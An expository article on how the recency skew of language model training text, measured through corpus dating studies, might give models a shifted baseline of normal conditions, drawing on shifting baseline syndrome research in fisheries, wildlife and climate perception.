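# Recency skew in language models' training text and their picture of normal conditions

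## Training text, knowledge cutoffs and shifting baselines

Language models learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in very large collections of writing, most of it from the last few decades. Because of this weighting toward recent text, or recency skew, a model might present current conditions as normal when they are one point on a long trend. Fish stocks, family sizes, city air and the powers of central banks, for example, have all changed a great deal over the centuries. Ecologists have studied a similar failing in people since the 1990s under the name of shifting baseline syndrome. No study seems to have tested directly whether language models share it, so the evidence has to come from related research on the age of training text, the year a model's answers assume, and how models handle questions and documents from the past.

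### From raw text to an assistant

Developers begin with a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, training lowers the average loss

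L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If nine in ten passages that begin "a good day's catch is" continue with a small number, the best prediction gives small numbers a probability of nine in ten. The formula doesn't account for whether a sentence is true or when it was written, although the surrounding words often hint at the date and a model can learn to use those hints.

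Any document in a corpus has a crawl date (when someone collected it), a writing date (when its author wrote it) and a subject date (the period it is about), and these are easy to confuse. For example, a web page collected in 2024 may contain a 1995 essay about cod in 1600. Recency skew concerns the writing date, so a corpus of mostly recent text can still contain a good deal of history.

Pretraining produces a model that continues any text plausibly. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example conversations, and then usually on ratings of its answers by people or other models. This stage can change how the model answers while leaving its store of facts much the same. For example, the model may have learned figures for the typical household in both 1850 and 2020, and post-training influences which ones it gives when a user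 doesn't name a year.

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training text stops. The model has no information about later events unless the user supplies it or the assistant can search the web. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of how such systems fail, gives the example of a user asking which club the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. This is a case of distribution shift, in which a model's training data and the data it receives in use follow different probability distributions. When the two differ because they come from different periods, the usual term is temporal misalignment. A model's effective cutoff for a given subject is the date that its knowledge of that subject best matches. This is often earlier than the stated cutoff, partly because people go on writing about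 an event for years afterwards.

### Shifting baseline syndrome

In his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that scientists in his field take their baseline, the past state against which they judge the present, from the start of their careers. They measure losses from that point, and when they retire, the next generation starts from the lower level and does the same. Suppose that fishing halves a stock during each thirty-year career. After three successive careers the stock has fallen by 87.5 per cent, but each generation of scientists has seen it fall by only half.

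Fisheries are especially prone to shifting baselines because counting began so late. *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions* (Thurstan, 2022) describes European fleets working the Grand Banks of the western Atlantic from the sixteenth century, and notes that by 1800 merchants had traded salted and cured fish for centuries. Marine science came later. A researcher who distrusts personal memory and turns to the data may therefore find a series that starts partway through the decline, and much of what specialists write about the sea has the same limitation.

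A late baseline can also make an ordinary observation puzzling. In New Zealand, young snapper were missing from nursery habitats that looked healthy. According to *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, the habitats seemed healthy because nobody had good records of their earlier state. The young fish had shifted from degraded low-salinity estuaries toward saltier water. Most modern stock assessments account for late baselines by including historical catches or by estimating how much fishing had already reduced a stock before the data begin. Old anecdotes can also mislead, and a manager who trusts an exaggerated one may run a fishery badly.

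Pauly's essay left open how to demonstrate the syndrome in a real population. Papworth and three colleagues addressed that question in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009). They distinguished generational amnesia, in which younger people base their idea of normal on their own experience because older people have not passed theirs on, from personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now. To demonstrate either, a researcher must show that the environment changed and that people's perceptions differ in a way that fits the change. Different perceptions between age groups are not enough on their own. If older people remember more birds but bird numbers never fell, the likelier explanation is a memory illusion, a false recollection of change. If numbers fell and neither old nor young people noticed,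 this is called change blindness.

The same conditions apply to a test of a language model. The tester needs a documented trend and must show that the model's account of normal is skewed toward the recent end of the record.

Field studies of shifting baseline syndrome often struggle to meet the requirement for a documented trend. Rivera Ramírez, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Oral history as a citizen science tool to understand biodiversity loss*, asked 112 residents of Morelia, a growing Mexican city, about fireflies. Generations differed in the damage they reported to firefly habitats, but not significantly in how they thought firefly numbers had changed. Morelia has no long-term monitoring of the insects, so older residents' memories had to serve both as evidence of the decline and as the standard for judging younger residents' perceptions. The study can therefore suggest the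 syndrome but not quite establish it.

### How common it is in people

The broadest test so far is Soga and Gaston's *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024), which brings together 73 case studies from 30 countries. Each study compared people of different ages, or with different lengths of experience in work such as fishing. Some researchers asked directly what state of nature people regarded as normal or healthy. Others asked, less directly, how much change people had perceived. Four studies covered two topics, which made 77 measures in all. Soga and Gaston classed a measure as "older hold higher baselines" if more than 70 per cent of its results were in that direction, whatever the size or statistical significance of the difference.

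| Subject of the measures | Total | Older people held the higher baseline | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people held the higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Natural resource depletion | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Biodiversity loss | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

The headline figure, which excludes unclear measures, is 55 of 64 measures, or 86 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 75 to 93). Including the unclear measures in the denominator lowers the share to 71 per cent. The size of the gap between generations varied widely. In one Alaskan study, the proportion of people who perceived worse water quality and availability was over 70 per cent lower in the younger generations than in the older ones, while other studies found almost no difference.

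Soga and Gaston acknowledge that several things could inflate the count. Researchers in fisheries often set out to find an effect of age or experience, and those who found none may not have published. All the studies compared age groups at a single time, so none tracked how a population's baseline changed. Most also gave no detailed record of past conditions at the site. The evidence for a real change, which Papworth requires, is therefore largely that nature was deteriorating in almost all the places concerned. That is reasonable evidence, but it cannot show whether older people remembered the amount of change correctly.

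The effect of age is less clear when researchers check people's answers against records. Lizzie Jones, who led a British survey on bird numbers, told Euronews (2020) that younger, less experienced people were less aware of how abundant species used to be. But Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, found no such effect in Harbin, in north-east China. They asked 1,018 people about a newly built district and its river and compared the answers with official data. The number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 in 2020.

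In Harbin, the length of time a person had known the place predicted how much they knew about it. The study's regression estimates suggest that someone who first knew it ten years later than an otherwise similar person would get about 16 per cent fewer answers right overall, and about 21 per cent fewer on questions about conditions before development. Most respondents judged the direction of change correctly, but respondents generally tended to say that things had improved. Gao and colleagues class this as personal amnesia in people who had been there for the decline. People who got their information from state-run television knew less about the earlier state of the area, and one of them had wrongly gathered from it that the river had never been seriously polluted this century. This is a correlation, and television viewers may differ in other ways, but it is the study's closest parallel to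 a language model, which gets every fact second-hand.

Two further studies cast doubt on the simple explanation that the young forget. In *Why do people misperceive long-term environmental change?*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues asked 311 people how 18 tree and bird species in Germany's Black Forest had fared since the respondents turned eighteen. Only 34 per cent of the judgements matched the records. Age made little difference, and people missed increases more often than declines. The study covers memory within a lifetime and does not measure loss between generations. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) compared generations in two communities in north-eastern Brazil, a small sample. They found no age difference in how people thought the availability of medicinal plants had changed, and they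 suggest that older residents may have kept the knowledge alive by teaching it. Whether people take a recent state as normal seems to depend on whether any account of the earlier state reaches them. For a model, that account would have to come from old documents and written history.

Nearly all of this research is about nature in decline. Baselines could also shift upward, so that a generation born after a long improvement sees clean water or low infant mortality as normal. Soga and Gaston could not tell whether such shifts are rare or just rarely studied. Applying shifting baseline syndrome to society and institutions is so far only an analogy, even when the subjects are people rather than language models.

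### Three faults a model might have

A language model could end up with a late baseline in more than one way, and a real fishery helps to distinguish them. Small boats catch sharks and rays around the Bijagós Archipelago, off Guinea-Bissau in West Africa. Historical catch data are lacking, so Leurs, Jabado and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing historical catch trends of threatened sharks and rays*, interviewed 75 fishers about typical trips in their first and most recent years at sea. They estimate that abundance fell by between 81.5 and 96.7 per cent from 1960 to 2020, depending on the group of species, which means these animals were roughly five to thirty times as plentiful in 1960 as in 2020.

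The simplest fault is missing knowledge. If the training text contained nothing about early catches in the Bijagós archipelago, the model has no data on how many guitarfish a boat brought home in 1960. It may produce an answer stating that the figure is unavailable, or it may give a number close to today's. Missing data would be unsurprising for a place like the Bijagós, since hardly anyone had written the numbers down.

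A model with the present-as-default fault has learned the history, and it describes the decline correctly when asked about 1960. But when a user asks what a healthy catch of rays looks like in the Bijagós, it gives the 2020 level without mentioning that sixty years of heavy fishing have reduced the catch to that level. A present-day answer is often the right one. For example, a trader who asks what the market will have on Tuesday doesn't need to know about catches in 1960. The fault arises when the question calls for a baseline, as questions about what is "healthy" or "natural" usually do. "Normal" can mean either "usual at the moment" or "as things ought to be", so testers who use the word have to make clear which they intend.

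Suppose a user pastes in a page from a 1962 fishing logbook that records thirty times as many rays as a modern trip would catch. A model with the third fault, judging old evidence by present-day expectations, would dismiss the figure as a recording error, a boast or a misidentified species. It would get the past wrong even though the information is in the prompt.

This fault is hard to test for because doubting a large number in an old record is sometimes justified. Leurs and colleagues, for example, removed the highest five per cent of the recalled catches as probable overestimates. Thurstan recommends asking who supplied a historical record, whether that person had an interest in misrepresenting a stock, and whether independent sources agree. A reader who rejects the logbook only because no boat lands that many rays today has not considered these questions about the record itself.

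These two problems loosely resemble Papworth's two kinds of amnesia. Missing knowledge is like generational amnesia, in which the earlier state was never passed on. Treating the present as the default is more like personal amnesia, except that the model has not lost the earlier information and can still give the figure for 1960 when asked for that year.

An out-of-date model, such as one with a 2010 cutoff, would give 2010 catches as current, so in a shrinking fishery it would lead users to expect too many fish. By contrast, a model with a short memory, whose baseline for normal conditions covers only the past few years, could report current landings correctly and still put the healthy level far too low. Developers can correct outdated catch figures by training on newer text, but this doesn't raise the low baseline and may lower it further, since each update adds more recent writing to a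 corpus that already consists mostly of it.

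## How recent the text in training corpora is

Recency skew depends on when the documents in a corpus were written, but most web corpora don't record this and usually include only a crawl date. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) and *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a web archive to estimate writing dates. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) sorted documents by crawl date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted the years that documents name, which is the closest of these measures to the date a document is about. Because these studies describe only the text that goes into a model, they can suggest where it is likely to lack knowledge of earlier conditions, but not which conditions it will call normal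 when a user asks.

Searching a document for a year seldom reveals when it was written, because few documents state that year. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), a paper on document search, reports that fewer than 2.5 per cent of the documents in its copies of Wikipedia mention the year of collection. Other methods estimate a document's age from its wording. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how computers answer questions about time, lists these separately from methods that estimate the period a document is about. Researchers who measure pretraining corpora have mostly relied on archives and crawl records instead.

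### When people wrote the pages

Much of the web text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected pages since 2008 and gives them away. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens for GPT-3, and that most other developers have also relied heavily on filtered versions of it. One filtered version, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), contains about 365 million English documents and 156 billion tokens, all from a single crawl in April 2019.

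Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled a million web addresses from C4 and looked up when the Internet Archive, which has saved web pages since 1996, first recorded each one. By this measure, 92 per cent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. A noticeable share dated from ten to twenty years before the crawl.

The estimate is rough, partly because the archive had records for only about 65 per cent of C4's addresses. The 92 per cent presumably refers to pages with a record, in which case about 60 per cent of the sample was recent by this measure, 5 per cent was older, and 35 per cent had no date. The archive also sometimes first recorded a page many months after it appeared, which makes the page look newer than it is.

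More seriously for the study of baselines, the method dates the web address rather than the writing. The largest single source of tokens in C4 was Google's patent site, and many of its patents were scanned from paper. A patent from 1890 would get the date on which the archive first recorded its web page. The archive began in 1996, so the method can't assign an earlier date to anything and would miss old writing even if C4 contained a lot of it.

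Two later studies used the same method but described its error in opposite terms. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which examined a collection of images and captions, calls the archive date an upper bound on when a page appeared, since a page must exist before anyone can archive it. Elazar and colleagues call it a lower bound on the document's date, since the owner may have rewritten the page between the first archive record and the crawl. Both descriptions are reasonable for ordinary web pages, but the lower bound fails when a page reproduces an old text, because the words are older than the page.

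Elazar and colleagues extended the dating to several other corpora. Where a corpus had no reliable dates, they randomly sampled 10,000 documents and dated each by its first archive date or the date it entered the corpus, whichever was earlier. Documents from the five years before September 2023 dominated RedPajama, an open reproduction of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, and OSCAR, a multilingual collection built from Common Crawl. Other corpora had a larger share from the early 2010s and before. These seem to be the latest published estimates of when general web text was written.

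The same study also gives a cruder indication of age, the share of addresses that use HTTPS, the encrypted successor to HTTP. Older websites are less likely to use it. The share was 62.5 per cent in C4 and 87.6 per cent in OSCAR. This is consistent with OSCAR's pages being newer, although many old sites switched to HTTPS between the two collections.

Collections of academic papers appear to contain more old text than the web corpora do. Elazar and colleagues found that a noticeable fraction of the papers in S2ORC and peS2o, which both have reliable dates, predates the internet. Some of this difference is real, since publishers and libraries have put old journals online. Some of it must come from the dating method, which can date a 1965 paper correctly but would give a web page with the same text a date after 1996. The paper collections are also small. S2ORC has about 60 billion tokens, compared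 with 2.7 trillion in mC4-en, the largest web corpus in the study.

### How the text changes by crawl year

More recent corpora combine many crawls. Of the three that Thomas and colleagues examined, FineWeb-Edu covers crawls from 2013 to 2025, DCLM-Baseline from 2013 to 2022 and Nemotron-CC from 2013 to 2024. These are crawl dates, so the corpora can include much text written before 2013.

Their content changes steadily with the crawl year. Documents became longer, and a standard compression program could shrink the later text further, which means that it contained more repeated patterns. The mix of topics and the mix of parts of speech both moved away from their 2013 values in nearly every year. Thomas and colleagues also used embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that documents with similar content get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each crawl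 year t to get a centre mₜ, and then measured its distance from the 2013 centre:

D(t) = ‖mₜ − m₂₀₁₃‖.

This distance grew almost without interruption in all three corpora, whichever embedding model was used. Its units have no natural meaning, so the paper compares the drift with the gaps between corpora. Over time, a single corpus moved about as far as the distance between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013, and about half the distance between FineWeb and DCLM. The crawl year can therefore matter as much as the choice between two differently filtered corpora, and the drift is large enough to affect how well a model trained on one crawl year predicts text from another.

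It is harder to say how much of the drift reflects changes in what people write. The sharpest yearly change in all three corpora came in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two. This followed changes in how Common Crawl found pages, not a sudden doubling of the web. For its January 2017 crawl, Common Crawl added the accessible pages within two links of a million leading sites ranked by the company Alexa. That spring it widened the search again, adding pages near the home pages of 16 million sites. Common Crawl counted 2.94 billion addresses in that later crawl, of which 550 million were new to its archive and 56 per cent had also been in the previous month's crawl.

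How Common Crawl picks pages adds to the difficulty. Baack, who interviewed its director and its main engineer, says the process has been almost entirely automatic since 2017. A program scores each site by how directly links from other sites lead to it, and high-scoring sites get more of their pages into the crawl. The program also gives priority to new addresses and to those it has not visited for a while. Even so, it has already visited about half the addresses in each monthly crawl. A later crawl year therefore mixes new writing, old pages collected again and pages from sites that the crawler had previously missed. The repeated pages make the drift smaller than the change in new writing alone, while the newly reached sites may make it larger.

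Filtering is a less likely cause of the trend. Developers score pages for quality and keep the better ones, so a gradual change in scores might have produced it. But Thomas and colleagues found that the average score was nearly constant across years in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and that Nemotron's mix of quality levels changed materially only in its last two years.

Text written by language models is a newer influence. In FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron, a detector's estimate of the probability that a page was AI-written stayed flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose sharply. So did the frequency of four expressions common in AI writing, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". The other trends began years earlier, so AI writing can't fully explain them, though it may have sped them up. DCLM's crawls end too early to show this rise.

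Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured the same rise in Common Crawl, before any developer's filtering. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. To correct for detector errors, they estimated the rate of missed AI writing from labelled test texts and the rate of false alarms from crawls before 2022, when there was little AI writing. After correction, the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24 per cent in August 2026 (95 per cent interval 22.9 to 24.4). The increase has accelerated, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since.

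Models may not have written or revised a quarter of training text, even if they wrote or revised a quarter of web pages. The figure counts pages regardless of length and includes pages that a person wrote and a model only revised. The share of such pages is also lower on the best-connected sites (11.6 per cent) than on the least connected (27.5 per cent), and Common Crawl takes more pages from well-connected sites.

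An article that a model produced in 2026 counts as new, but its content may come from the older text on which the model trained. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to influence the style and norms of later ones through such articles. If an earlier model described a depleted river as typical, later models could also learn that description from its articles, though nobody seems to have tested this.

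### Which years the text names

The Allen Institute for AI has made the training data for its language model OLMo 2 public, so outsiders can analyze it. Pretraining used a large general web corpus first, then a smaller, more carefully selected one. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched both for the phrase "In [year]", with every year from 1900 to 2100. They did not count all four-digit numbers because many are not years. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first corpus and 2010 in the second, although the training text runs to December 2023. In the example conversations for post-training, the most frequent year was 2023.

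A peak so far before the cutoff doesn't mean that most of the text dates from 2008. Writers keep mentioning a year long after it ends, and there has been little time for them to mention the latest years. Suppose that people write the same amount every year, and that each year's writing names its own year ten times, the previous year five times and the year before that twice. A corpus that stops at the end of 2023 would then contain 17 mentions of 2021, 15 of 2022 and only 10 of 2023, even though the amount of writing never changed. Real mentions continue for decades, so the peak can fall much further before the cutoff.

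Another count from the same data gives a later date. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked at the verb that follows "In [year] there" and found the first year for which present and future forms ("is", "are", "will") outnumber past ones ("was", "were"). This year was 2020 in a sample of the first-stage text and 2024 in a sample of the second-stage text. A looser count, which accepted a year and a verb anywhere in the same sentence, gave 2017 and 2023. Verb tense is a better guide to the writing date than the number of mentions, because tense depends on when the author was writing, while the number of mentions is closer to a measure of what the text is about.

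Neither count measures how much the corpus contains about earlier centuries. The search for "In [year]" began at 1900, so it would have skipped a sentence about cod in 1750. A mention of a year also doesn't guarantee useful detail. A sentence that begins "In 1950" may give the size of that year's catch, or it may only say that a fishing company was founded.

### Why old text is scarce

Text from before the 1990s is online only if somebody scanned or retyped it, and much of it has never been digitized. General crawlers miss a large part of the older text that is online. Baack notes that Common Crawl rarely collects PDF files, the format libraries use for many of their scans. Developers do add some older writing deliberately, often from Project Gutenberg, a free library consisting mostly of books whose copyright has expired.

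Copyright makes books from some periods harder to include in training data than others. In the United States, protection for a book from the middle of the twentieth century can last 95 years from publication, so in 2026 anything published from 1931 onward may still be under copyright. Open collections can freely include Victorian books but have to be careful with books from the 1950s. Some protected works still get into training data. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in both the RedPajama and Pile corpora was a modern encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens. But developers who avoid protected books have a gap in their data between about 1930 and the spread of the web in the 1990s. Many of the declines that matter for shifting baselines happened partly during this gap, which includes the first three decades of the decline in sharks and rays around the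 Bijagós archipelago.

Scanning also introduces errors, because optical character recognition software, which turns a picture of a page into text, misspells words in predictable ways and sometimes omits them. Dodge and colleagues found that some older patents from outside the English-speaking world had been processed with this software and then machine-translated. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) rejoined words that the software had split at line ends and discarded fragments with too many capitals or symbols. They also removed library stamps and catalogue numbers, which are modern additions to old pages.

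Quality filters may remove old prose more often than recent prose, although the evidence for this is thin. C4's filters dropped lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99 per cent likely to be English. A badly scanned page from 1820 could fail both tests. Other developers train a program to recognise text that resembles a chosen reference set. For the web portion of The Pile, the reference set was pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted by April 2020. Baack warns that strict filtering of this kind selects for superficial resemblance to the reference text. Such a filter could reject a Georgian sermon because its style differs from that of pages popular on Reddit.

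The closest thing to a measurement is in *Who's in and who's out?*, which found that newer web addresses passed a filter somewhat more often than older ones. However, that filter judged images and captions, and only 22.7 per cent of the million addresses had an archive date. The comparison is also limited to the web era, so it includes no prose from earlier centuries. A simple, direct test would be to run clean and badly scanned passages from several centuries through the filters that developers use and record how many pass.

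### How much old text there is

Luo and colleagues assembled one of the larger open collections of historical English text to train a model on nothing later than 1913. The cleaned collection contains about 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, most of them from the nineteenth century. By comparison, *TiC-LM* (2025) describes a web corpus of 2.9 trillion English tokens from 114 Common Crawl releases between May 2013 and July 2024. The historical collection is about 1.9 per cent of that size.

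A developer can raise the share of old text by repeating it. If H is the size of the old collection, W the size of the web corpus and k the number of copies, old text makes up kH ÷ (W + kH) of the mixture. For that share to reach 10 per cent, k must equal W ÷ (9H). The table applies the formula to two real corpora and a hypothetical one of 15 trillion tokens.

| Web corpus | Tokens | Old collection relative to it | Copies needed for a 10 per cent share |
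|---|---|---|---|
| mC4-en, crawls to August 2022 | 2.7 trillion | 2.0% | about 6 |
| *TiC-LM*, crawls from 2013 to 2024 | 2.9 trillion | 1.9% | about 6 |
| Imagined larger corpus | 15 trillion | 0.36% | about 31 |

These percentages are approximate. Each project splits text into tokens differently, and *TiC-LM* by default keeps pages that recur from one month to the next, which inflates its total. The web corpora also contain some old writing, but nobody has measured how much. Repeating old books has limited benefit, since thirty copies of a book contain no more facts about 1850 than one copy does.

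The 54 billion tokens are also far from all the English text that survives. Luo and colleagues list two larger efforts. One used 80 billion tokens for a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The other used 260 billion tokens for a 1930 cutoff, though that total may include repeated passes over the same text. Even 260 billion tokens would be only 9 per cent of the *TiC-LM* corpus and 1.7 per cent of the imagined one.

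The supply of older text can grow quickly when a large library releases its scans. Almost 98 per cent of the collection that Luo and colleagues built comes from Institutional Books, a set of digitized volumes from Harvard's library released in 2025. Their nine other sources, which include British Library books, parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and trial records from the Old Bailey, total only about 1.25 billion tokens. Luo and colleagues have since released the cleaned collection, so other developers can add it to their training text without repeating the work.

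More books will not fill every gap, because a library holds what publishers thought worth printing and what its buyers chose. None of the listed sources is a collection of logbooks, market records or household accounts, where people recorded ordinary catches, prices and family sizes. A historian who wanted a baseline for any of these would probably look in such records first.

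## Why recent text might, or might not, set a model's idea of normal

Even a corpus that included logbooks and household accounts would contain far more recent writing than old. When a user asks about a typical catch without naming a year, the model has to give one answer, though it was trained on passages about many periods. Probability theory helps show when the recent passages would determine that answer.

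### An answer as a mixture of periods

Let t be a period that an answer could describe, such as 1900, 1970 or today. The probability that a model gives a particular answer is then

p(answer | question) = Σₜ w(t | question) × p(answer | question, t).

The weight w(t | question) is the probability that the model treats the question as one about period t, and the weights add up to 1. The other term is the probability of the answer given that period. The formula describes the model's behaviour and doesn't require the model to store a list of periods and weights. It is useful because pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its corpus. If a model matched them perfectly, w(t | question) would be the fraction of the passages answering the question that belong to period t.

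Take an invented fishery that landed 100 tonnes a year in 1900, 40 in 1970 and 10 today. Of the passages that give its annual catch, 2 per cent concern 1900, 8 per cent concern 1970 and 90 per cent concern today. Over many repetitions of an undated question, the model's average answer would be

0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.90 × 10 = 14.2 tonnes.

The model would output 10 nine times in ten and 100 once in fifty. It would almost never output 14.2, because no passage gives that figure. The average catch would be 50 if the three periods were weighted equally.

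In practice the early figure may be rarer still. Developers often adjust how a model's words are picked so that likely answers come up more often. A common method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of answers giving 10 tonnes rises from 90 to 99.2 per cent, and the share giving 100 tonnes falls from 2 to about 0.05 per cent.

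Naming a period changes the weights. If the question contains a cue c, each weight changes in proportion to how common the cue is in passages about that period:

w(t | question, c) ∝ w(t | question) × p(c | question, t).

Suppose the user mentions sailing smacks, an old type of fishing boat, and the term is ten times as common in passages about 1900 as in the others. The words "in 1900" are a much stronger cue, because they are perhaps 500 times as common in passages about 1900 as in the others.

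| Cue in the question | Weight on 1900 | Weight on 1970 | Weight on today | Average answer (tonnes) | Most likely answer (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 8% | 90% | 14.2 | 10 |
| "Sailing smacks" | 17% | 7% | 76% | 27.3 | 10 |
| "In 1900" | 91% | 1% | 8% | 92.2 | 100 |

The weaker cue nearly doubles the average, but the most likely answer is still 10. Because the present starts with 45 times the weight of 1900, a cue would have to be more than 45 times as common in passages about 1900 as in passages about the present to make 100 the most likely answer.

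The three possible faults correspond to different parts of the formula. If the model is missing knowledge, p(answer | question, 1900) is wrong, so naming the year doesn't help. If the model treats the present as the default, that term is right, but the model puts nearly all the weight on today when a question is undated. If the model reads old evidence as present-day, it shifts the weights too little in response to a strong cue in the prompt, such as the date on a logbook.

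The weights apply only to passages that answer the question, so we can't get them directly by measuring when the text in the whole corpus was written. For example, most passages about whaling from Nantucket may describe the nineteenth century, even in a corpus written almost entirely in the twenty-first.

### Short baselines in everyday writing

People who write about their own time seldom state the year. Someone posting on a forum may write that the boats are landing about ten tonnes, whereas a historian who gives the catch for 1900 has to name the year. An undated question therefore resembles passages about the author's own time more than it resembles history. Suppose that, in the invented fishery, 80 per cent of passages about today omit the year, as do 20 per cent of those about 1970 and 5 per cent of those about 1900. Passages about today then make up almost 98 per cent of undated passages,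 compared with 90 per cent of all passages, and the average answer falls from 14.2 to 10.8 tonnes. Authors in 1900 presumably omitted the year just as often as authors do now, but a modern corpus contains little of their writing.

The people who write the training text may also have short baselines. Surveys of shifting baseline syndrome suggest this for nature in general, and tweets about the weather allow a more precise estimate. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The study counted the tweets containing weather words in each county and week, and compared the counts with local temperatures, using the county's average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990 as a fixed reference. It also controlled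 for rain, cloud, humidity, season and the number of Twitter users.

People tweeted more about a temperature that was unusual for the place and season than about the same temperature where it was typical. The effect faded with repetition. In cold conditions, a week 3°C below the reference temperature drew extra comment at first, but not after more than five consecutive years of similar cold. Comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

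From these results, Moore and colleagues estimated the baseline B that people use in year y as a weighted average of local temperatures T from two to eight years earlier:

B(y) = Σₖ wₖ T(y − k), for k = 2 to 8.

Temperatures from two to four years earlier had the most influence. A baseline that moves with recent temperatures hides a long-term trend. If a place warms by 0.05°C every year and the temperatures from two to eight years earlier count equally, the baseline is on average five years old, so each year seems 0.25°C warmer than normal. After eighty years the place has warmed by 4°C, but the latest year still seems only 0.25°C warmer. Moore and colleagues applied their own weights to 40 simulations of a century with high emissions. Despite the large warming, the United States was cooler than its moving baseline in an average of 26 per cent of years.

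People's moods did not adjust in the same way. Even after five to ten years of exposure, tweets that contained no weather words were still more negative during these hot or cold weeks. People had apparently stopped remarking on the weather but still suffered from it. For a model trained on such writing, a lack of complaint would be poor evidence that conditions are harmless or long-standing.

In Route Fifty's *Why Americans Might Never Notice Climate Change’s Hotter Weather* (2019), the sociologist Aaron McCright objected that Moore and colleagues' analysis of tweets ignored how long each person had lived in an area. He also pointed out that news coverage of a cold snap can prompt tweets about it, and that Twitter users don't represent all Americans. Moore and colleagues had found that media organisations sent less than 5 per cent of the tweets in a sample, but accepted that news might influence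 what individuals post. These objections are serious for a claim about public perception but matter less for one about training text, which doesn't represent all Americans either. Even if newcomers or journalists cause some of the short baseline, it is still present in the text. A greater limitation is that tweets differ from the longer documents that make up most of a pretraining corpus.

News articles are closer to that material. In *A hot topic in hot times*, Pianta and Sisco (2020) studied 1.7 million online articles that mentioned climate change or global warming in the 28 countries then in the European Union. They compared each week's temperature with averages over the previous one to twenty years. Differences from the five-year average had the strongest effect on the weekly number of articles, and differences from the fifteen- to twenty-year averages had half that effect. A week 1°C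 warmer than the five-year average went with a rise of 0.018 standard deviations in coverage, compared with 0.010 for a week 1°C warmer than the 1951–1980 average.

Both effects are small. The study also measured only when journalists wrote about climate change, not which baseline their articles used. A warm March may prompt an article that describes warming since the nineteenth century, so journalists who compare the weather with recent years could still add text with a long baseline to the corpus.

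### Scientific records that start late

Wildlife data, like fisheries data, can begin partway through a decline. Mihoub, Henle and colleagues (2017), in *Setting temporal baselines for biodiversity*, collected the start dates of wildlife monitoring schemes in Europe, which has some of the oldest and most intensive monitoring in the world. About 12.5 per cent began before 1950, and 50.6 per cent began in 1990 or later. By the time most schemes started, the main human pressures on wildlife had passed half their present level, or had peaked and fallen. A few schemes were much older, including one for mammals that began in 1538, but these mostly covered small areas or lacked a systematic method.

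The Living Planet Index, a widely quoted measure of wildlife decline, starts in 1970. Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026) reports that the latest edition tracks 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species up to 2022 and shows an average decline of 73 per cent. That figure is the average change in the size of those populations, about half of which are stable or growing, not the share of the world's wild animals that has been lost. Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024) notes that very few of the populations have data going back to 1970.

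A late starting date can make a depleted region look comparatively healthy. In the 2024 edition of the index, the average decline was 76 per cent in Africa but only 35 per cent in Europe and Central Asia. The notes to WWF's *Catastrophic 73% decline in the average size of global wildlife populations* (2024) explain that Europe and North America had already suffered large losses before 1970. Suppose one region lost 80 per cent of its wildlife before 1970 and 35 per cent of the remainder afterwards. It would have 13 per cent left. A region that lost nothing before 1970 and 76 per cent afterwards would have 24 per cent left, although its decline in the index would be more than twice as large. A model that learned only the index figures could describe both trends correctly and still be wrong about which region had kept more of its wildlife.

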